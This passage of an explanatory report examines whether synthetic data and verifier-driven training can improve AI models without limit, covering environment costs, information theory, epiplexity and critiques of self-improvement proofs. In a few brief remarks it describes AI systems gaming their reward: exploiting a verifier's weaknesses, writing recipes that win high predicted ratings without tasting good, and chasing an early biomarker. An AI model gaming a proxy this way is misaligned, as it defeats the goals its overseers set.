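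Agents need whole environments to practise in, such as working copies of websites. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted more than 35 suppliers. They estimate that a copy of one website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 300 sites would cost $6 million, a small sum for a leading developer, which can reuse them for later models. One site costs as much as 10,000 GPU-hours at the assumed price of $2 per hour.

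Professional work is harder to reproduce. Doctors, lawyers and finance specialists design the tasks, write solutions and decide how to grade them, usually on contracts of at least three months. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, one of the firms that supply these experts, earns close to $1 billion a year. These figures are analysts' estimates, and the price of an environment does not measure how much a model improves by training in it. An expensive set of legal tasks that stays difficult for a year may be worth more than a cheap website that an agent masters in a day.

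### Can models build the environments?

Models already do much of the work of preparing training data for programming. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, often with tests that show whether the change works. Microsoft AI started with 102 million pull requests from GitHub and kept about 4.87 million that met its first requirements, including a link to a report of the problem being addressed. A language model then reads each project and writes the instructions for installing it in an isolated container.

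The pipeline runs the project's tests before and after the human programmer's fix. It keeps the task only if at least one test goes from failing to passing, then checks that an empty answer fails and the human fix succeeds. Many tasks were still unsuitable because their descriptions were too vague to convey what the hidden tests required. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a similar public project that produced only 21,336 tasks from 450,000 pull requests, fewer than 5%.

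SWE-smith depends less on the supply of past fixes. It has a model put errors into working code and keeps those that make an existing test fail. Breaking a program is much easier than repairing it, so a model can make many hard tasks from one project. But people wrote most of the original software and its tests, and invented errors may differ from the ones programmers make. Errors in code that no test covers are useless for training.

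There is less evidence outside programming. Kourabi and Patel expect models to write more of the rubrics that developers use to grade professional work, but report that people still write most of them. Microsoft's simulated booking systems and SPADE's games show that models can write simple environments with clear rules. A realistic simulation of a law firm or hospital would also need a grader that recognises good work, and none of these projects has shown that a model can build such a grader unaided.

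### What the overall trend can tell us

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, shows no slowdown through September 2026. The limits described above are therefore unlikely to have stopped overall progress so far. The index can't show whether the gains from any one source of data have leveled off, because leading models improve through several sources at once.

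OpenAI's models, for example, may have kept improving while new pretraining data contributed nothing. Kourabi and Patel say that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. Conversely, the index could level off because developers cut their spending, even though synthetic data could still improve models further.

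A steady trend over time can also hide rapid growth in the compute needed to sustain it. Suppose a score rises by 10 points whenever compute grows tenfold, and developers use four times as much compute each year. The score then rises by about 6 points a year, a straight line on a chart, but each year's gain takes four times as much compute as the one before.

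## Is there a sound argument that machine-made data has no upper bound?

No argument so far proves that machine-made data can improve models without limit. There is a sound case for the weaker claim that, with a good checker or enough computation, a model can learn things from such data that it had not learned from human text. Recent attempts to prove that self-improvement must fail rely on assumptions that many real training methods do not meet.

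### The argument and a gap in it

The case for unlimited gains has four premises:

1. Given enough compute, models and programs can produce any amount of data.
2. A verifier, or the world itself, can separate the good data from the bad.
3. Training on the good data produces a better model, which generates better data.
4. The better model can go through the same cycle again, as often as its owner likes.

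Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because a total can rise forever without passing a fixed limit. If the first cycle improves a model by 1 point and each later cycle adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 2 points. The argument needs a fifth premise, that the gains do not shrink too fast.

Even a total without a limit may be of little practical use. If successive cycles add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 points and so on, the total eventually passes any number, but it takes 12,367 cycles to pass 10 points and about 272 million to pass 20.

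### Who holds which version

Cowsik and colleagues make the most sweeping claim. Their long-term aim is a model that writes its own pretraining data, which they call an "effectively unbounded source of training data, limited by compute rather than human knowledge". This describes the supply of data, the first premise, but their own fitted performance curves level off at a floor because self-play cannot supply contingent information.

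Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, emphasize the second premise more. They argue that human text is nearly exhausted as a source of progress in mathematics, coding and science, and that agents should learn from the consequences of their own actions. They think a fixed procedure for generating data is not enough, because an improving agent soon outgrows it. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

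Silver and Sutton describe AlphaZero's ability to improve with scale as "potentially unlimited". They also concede that such agents never moved from simulations with one clear reward to open-ended real tasks. They propose a research programme and give examples in its favour, but they don't try to prove that gains would continue forever.

Silver is now pursuing a stricter version at Ineffable Intelligence. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company uses reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. Sequoia is an investor, and its announcement is evidence of the plan, not of its success.

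*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines an open-ended system, roughly, as one that keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. It argues that any superhuman AI must have this property and that the ingredients for it already exist. The first claim, if correct, makes endless novelty a requirement for superhuman AI, but it doesn't show that any system can meet that requirement.

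Liu and colleagues want self-improving models too, but their call for outside information amounts to rejecting the closed version of the argument.

### Why reprocessing a corpus adds no facts

The main objection comes from information theory. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose that Y depends on X, and that someone makes Z using only Y, plus random choices unrelated to X. Then

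I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

By the data-processing inequality, the synthetic text that a model makes from a corpus of human text can't contain more information about the world than the corpus does.

For example, someone tosses a coin out of sight, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports the result. The report carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss, out of a possible 1. A model could turn the report into a thousand news stories, but a person who read them all would still have at most 0.53 bits about the toss. A second witness, equally accurate and independent of the first, would raise the total to 0.74 bits.

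The inequality holds for every kind of model and any amount of compute. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a model's random choices usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, which is a fixed calculation. Generating synthetic text is then deterministic, and by the classical measure of information it seems to add nothing to the model and the data it started with.

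But a model never extracts everything in its corpus. The inequality limits what the text contains, and a model can learn much less than that. Rewritten pages can therefore help a model absorb facts that were already there, as the pretraining experiments suggest. A source that can help only in this way has an upper bound, because the model can't learn more than the corpus contains.

### What a verifier adds

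The inequality applies only if the corpus is the sole link between the world and the synthetic data. A verifier can be a second link, like the second witness. When a computer runs a new program and the program crashes, nobody had written that result down beforehand. If V stands for the verifier's verdicts, the bound becomes

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y,V),

which is higher whenever the verdicts carry something that the corpus lacks.

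The effect of selection has a simple measure. Suppose a verifier accepts a share a of a model's answers and always gives the same answer the same verdict. The accepted answers then follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the old one is

log₂(1/a) bits.

If the verifier keeps one sample in 1,024, the shift is log₂(1,024) = 10 bits for each kept sample.

Those 10 bits measure how large the shift is, not how useful it is. Keeping only the longest 1 in 1,024 answers would also shift the distribution by 10 bits. If the filter kept answers at random, the distribution would not change.

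The verifier also has to be more accurate when correct answers are rarer. If one answer in 1,024 is correct, and a verifier accepts every correct answer but also one in 1,000 wrong answers, just over half of what it accepts will be wrong. If half the answers were correct, the same verifier would accept only one wrong answer for every 1,000 correct ones.

Repeating the cycle makes selection far more powerful, which is the best argument for the fourth premise. To shift a distribution by 100 bits in one step, a developer would have to generate about 10³⁰ samples for each one kept. Ten rounds of 10 bits each could achieve the same shift with about 10,000 samples across all rounds for each one kept, if training fully absorbs each round's shift. The verifier must also detect progress along the way. A proof checker that accepts only complete proofs can't detect partial progress, so a model needs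 easier problems as stepping stones.

On a fixed problem, though, selection adds fewer bits as the model improves. It shifts the distribution by 1 bit when half the answers pass and by zero when they all do. A model that starts with one correct answer in 1,024 can gain at most 10 bits in total from that problem, however long it trains. The cycle therefore depends on a steady supply of harder problems.

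### What computation alone can add

AlphaZero is a puzzle for classical information theory. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short, but the trained network takes up megabytes and contains knowledge of openings and tactics that no person gave it. By classical measures it learned almost nothing, because anyone with unlimited time could have worked out the same things from the rules.

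Finzi and colleagues solve the puzzle by measuring information for a learner with limited compute. For a dataset X, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. They then find the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data, given the program's predictions. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, the learnable structure that Liu and colleagues measured in self-play data. The second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to that learner.

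Random digits have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. The same is true of the output of a good pseudorandom generator, even though a short program produces it, because no learner with a realistic amount of compute can find the pattern.

They tested the idea on the simplest cellular automata, single rows of on-or-off cells that can follow only 256 possible rules. Language models had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had nothing more to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly, and the measured epiplexity was high.

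The three generating programs were almost the same length and used the same amount of computation. Computation can therefore create something to learn, but two of the three produced data with almost no learnable structure. Finzi and colleagues' theory implies that if a short, fast program can undo a transformation, the transformation can add only about that program's length in information. They conclude that developers who want data with more to learn should prefer transformations that are easy to carry out and hard to reverse.

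Changing the order of existing data can have a similar effect. The researchers trained some models on chess games from the website Lichess, with each game's moves followed by the final position, and trained others on the same games with the final position first. Predicting the moves from the final position was harder, since a model has to infer how the game got there, and that order had higher epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, the models trained on it were as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

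A model can learn a skill that the process behind its data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote an example about a detective story from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The writer may choose the murderer first and then add the clues, but a model that predicts the murderer's name at the end has to reason from the clues.

They built a small version of this situation with sequences of eight symbols. A table gave the probability of each symbol following each other symbol. A program generated sequences from the whole table, while the model was given a table with some entries missing. The model learned to use the entries it had and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence itself, which the program that generated the sequences did not do.

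This answers the objection that a model trained on generated data can at best copy its generator. It doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because these models learned to use what the rules or the data already implied, without learning any new facts about the outside world.

### How far epiplexity supports the argument

Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity has no general upper limit, assuming, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. But the growth they can guarantee is very slow, because it is proportional to the logarithm of the data's length. Making the data a million times longer guarantees only about 20 times the increase that doubling it does. The proof also doesn't show how to construct such data.

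Real datasets seem to do better. For data that follows the usual scaling law, the researchers estimate that the structure a learner could extract with unlimited compute is proportional to

D^(1−β),

where D is the number of tokens and β describes how quickly loss falls as the dataset grows. If β is 0.3, ten times as much data contains about five times as much structure. Any fixed dataset has a limit, and a growing one does not. But the formula assumes that the new data continues to follow the same scaling law, which is exactly what a sceptic about synthetic data would question.

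More compute can also reduce the amount of structure a model has to learn. When a model has too little compute to run rule 54 step by step, it has to learn shortcuts, such as how certain moving shapes behave when they collide. In one experiment, the researchers let models work through the intermediate steps. Beyond a certain amount of compute, this suddenly became the better method, and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the model had found the short rule behind the data. Finzi and colleagues think this is uncommon with natural data. It is a real possibility with data from a simple program, and a model that has found the program has little left to learn from more of its output.

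The biggest problem, which Finzi and colleagues also stress, is that structure isn't necessarily useful. Even if there is provably always more to learn, what remains may not be worth learning. A model could keep learning about colliding shapes in ever larger automata without getting better at medicine or law.

### Proofs that self-improvement must fail

Some researchers claim to have proved the opposite. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, describes a loop in which each model trains on the mixture

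α × (real data) + (1 − α) × (the previous model's output).

In his account, truly autonomous self-improvement requires α, the share of fresh real data, to fall towards zero. He derives that the model then loses variety and drifts randomly away from the truth, much as in the collapse experiments. He argues that combining several models would only delay this, because the group would still be learning from itself. He concludes that superhuman AI is not near unless developers add symbolic methods, which search for explicit programs that could have produced the data.

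The conclusion depends heavily on how α changes over successive rounds. Zenil himself shows that if α stays at any fixed value above zero, and the model can represent the mixture exactly, the loop converges to the real distribution. If α stays at 1%, less than 1% of the original error would remain after 500 rounds.

The error can shrink towards zero even if the share α does too. Leaving aside new errors, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If α is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after 1,000 rounds is about a thousandth of what it was, and it continues towards zero. If α falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the error remains forever. Whether the error approaches zero depends on whether the sum of the shares grows without limit. A revised version of Zenil's paper accepts this condition. In practice, each round also adds new error,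 which would have to shrink as well, for instance because the datasets grow.

Zenil's view of autonomy also treats independence from people and isolation from the world as the same thing, but an AI that operates a telescope gets new real data that no person wrote. Silver and Sutton agree with him about the isolated case, warning that an agent without contact with reality would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They disagree with him about whether a self-improving AI would have to be isolated.

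Verifiers are the other weak point. Zenil's theorems cover models that train on their predecessors' output without any selection. In a separate remark, he argues that verifiers would need to supply a perfect signal and that no such signal exists for open-ended subjects. He exempts formal environments that a computer can execute, so his result doesn't cover games, formal proofs or much of programming.

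Outside those areas, an imperfect verifier can still help, since a filter that lets some wrong answers through can greatly raise the share of correct ones. Zenil's warning about imperfect verifiers is fair, because models learn to exploit a verifier's weaknesses as training goes on. But this is a practical risk that depends on the verifier, and he has not proved that it always outweighs the gains.

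The revised version of the paper also corrects the original's claim that symbolic methods escape the data-processing inequality. They can't, because a program inferred from data is still a function of that data. Such methods may help a learner with limited compute find structure it would otherwise miss, which is the kind of gain epiplexity measures.

### Games, proofs and software

How well the premises hold depends on the subject. Liu and colleagues compare how hard it is to set and check a task with how hard it is to do it. In mathematics, doing the task is usually much harder. In grammar correction there is little difference, and in healthcare, judging an answer may be harder for a model than giving one.

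Games come closest to satisfying all four premises, since their rules settle every result. But a game such as Go has an upper bound. It has a finite number of positions, so perfect play exists, and a program that reached it could not get better results. AlphaZero, the example that supporters like best, is therefore not a case of unlimited improvement. The limit is still remote, since Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, as Sequoia Capital notes.

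Formal mathematics has no final position of that kind. There is no end to the theorems a model could prove, and a proof checker can grade all of them. But there are two limits. The first is that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, so a checker for that system can never confirm them. Finzi and colleagues mention an example from a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. Nearly all long strings of digits are too complex for any short program to generate, but beyond a certain level of complexity, a given system can't prove this about any particular string.

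The more practical limit is that most provable statements are worthless. A model could prove 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on forever, and every proof would pass. The checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting, so people or another model have to judge that. The Guide did this in the theorem-proving experiment described earlier.

Software is a less clear case. A computer can easily run a program and measure its speed or memory use, which produces facts that no corpus contained. Checking whether the program does what its users wanted is harder, because the tests are only as good as someone's description of the task.

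Software testers seldom have to wait for faults that would take a long time to appear. For example, a program that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number runs out of numbers after 49.7 days, but a tester can produce the same fault in seconds by setting the clock forward.

### Matters of taste

For some tasks, people's reactions are the only evidence available. Silver and Sutton distinguish between an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it and a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was good. They argue that relying on the expert's kind of judgement leads to an "impenetrable ceiling", because an agent can't discover strategies that the judge fails to appreciate. The eater's report is based on the cake itself, so an agent can earn a reward for a recipe that every expert would have rejected.

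The ceiling from expert judgement may be higher than this suggests. People can often recognise a good solution that they could not have produced, so a model can surpass its judges' own ability before they become unable to tell better solutions from worse ones.

The eater's report also has limits. A model can write a million recipes quickly, but someone has to bake and taste them. A developer could use a few thousand tastings to train a second model to predict ratings, but the first model could then learn to write recipes that get high predicted ratings without tasting good. And if people already give the best cakes full marks, their ratings can't guide further improvement.

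Silver and Sutton suggest a compromise in which a neural network combines measurements from the world into a reward, and occasional feedback from users adjusts the combination. A fitness assistant, for example, might be rewarded based on its user's heart rate, sleep and steps. They expect a small amount of human feedback to support a large amount of learning. But the measurements can mislead. A drug that slows the heart would lower a user's resting heart rate without making them fitter, and the user would have to notice this and correct the reward.

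### Facts that take experiments and time

In empirical science, claims are verified by testing them against the world, which can settle questions that no corpus can. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained only on the thinking of an earlier century. Depending on the century, it would explain physical events by spirits, gods or Newton's laws. They argue that people moved beyond each view by forming and testing hypotheses, and that an AI would have to do the same.

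More text can't replace the test, because different explanations often fit the same observations. Suppose that people who take a certain vitamin live longer. The vitamin may help, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. Zenil argues more generally that a model can reproduce observations very well and still fail to predict the effect of an intervention. A million synthetic patient records based on the real ones would show the same pattern. An experiment that assigned the vitamin at random could show whether it helps.

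Real-world experiments also give noisy results, so they can need many observations, while a unit test gives a result after one run. For example, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a treatment that helps 55% of patients from one that helps 50%, at the usual 5% significance level.

Slow experiments also limit progress because they allow few rounds of selection, and repeated rounds are much more powerful than one large round. Suppose each drug trial takes five years. Testing 1,024 candidates and keeping the one that works is a selection of 10 bits. Testing a million in the same five years would cost about a thousand times as much and raise this to only 20 bits. A second round of 1,024 would also bring the total to 20 bits, for about twice the original cost, but it would take another five years. Twenty years allows four such rounds, while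 a model that learns from one-hour software tests could complete about 175,000 in that time.

Compute can shorten some of this work. A model can discard candidates that contradict known chemistry, and Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent looking for stronger materials could learn partly from a simulator. These methods help to choose better experiments, but they use only facts that people or instruments have already recorded.

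Researchers sometimes use an early sign, such as a blood test after three months, in place of the final result. In 20 years this would allow 80 rounds instead of four. But the AI would then aim for the early sign, and a drug can improve a blood test without helping the patient. Researchers would still have to wait the five years to find out whether the early sign still predicts the final result for the drugs the AI has chosen.
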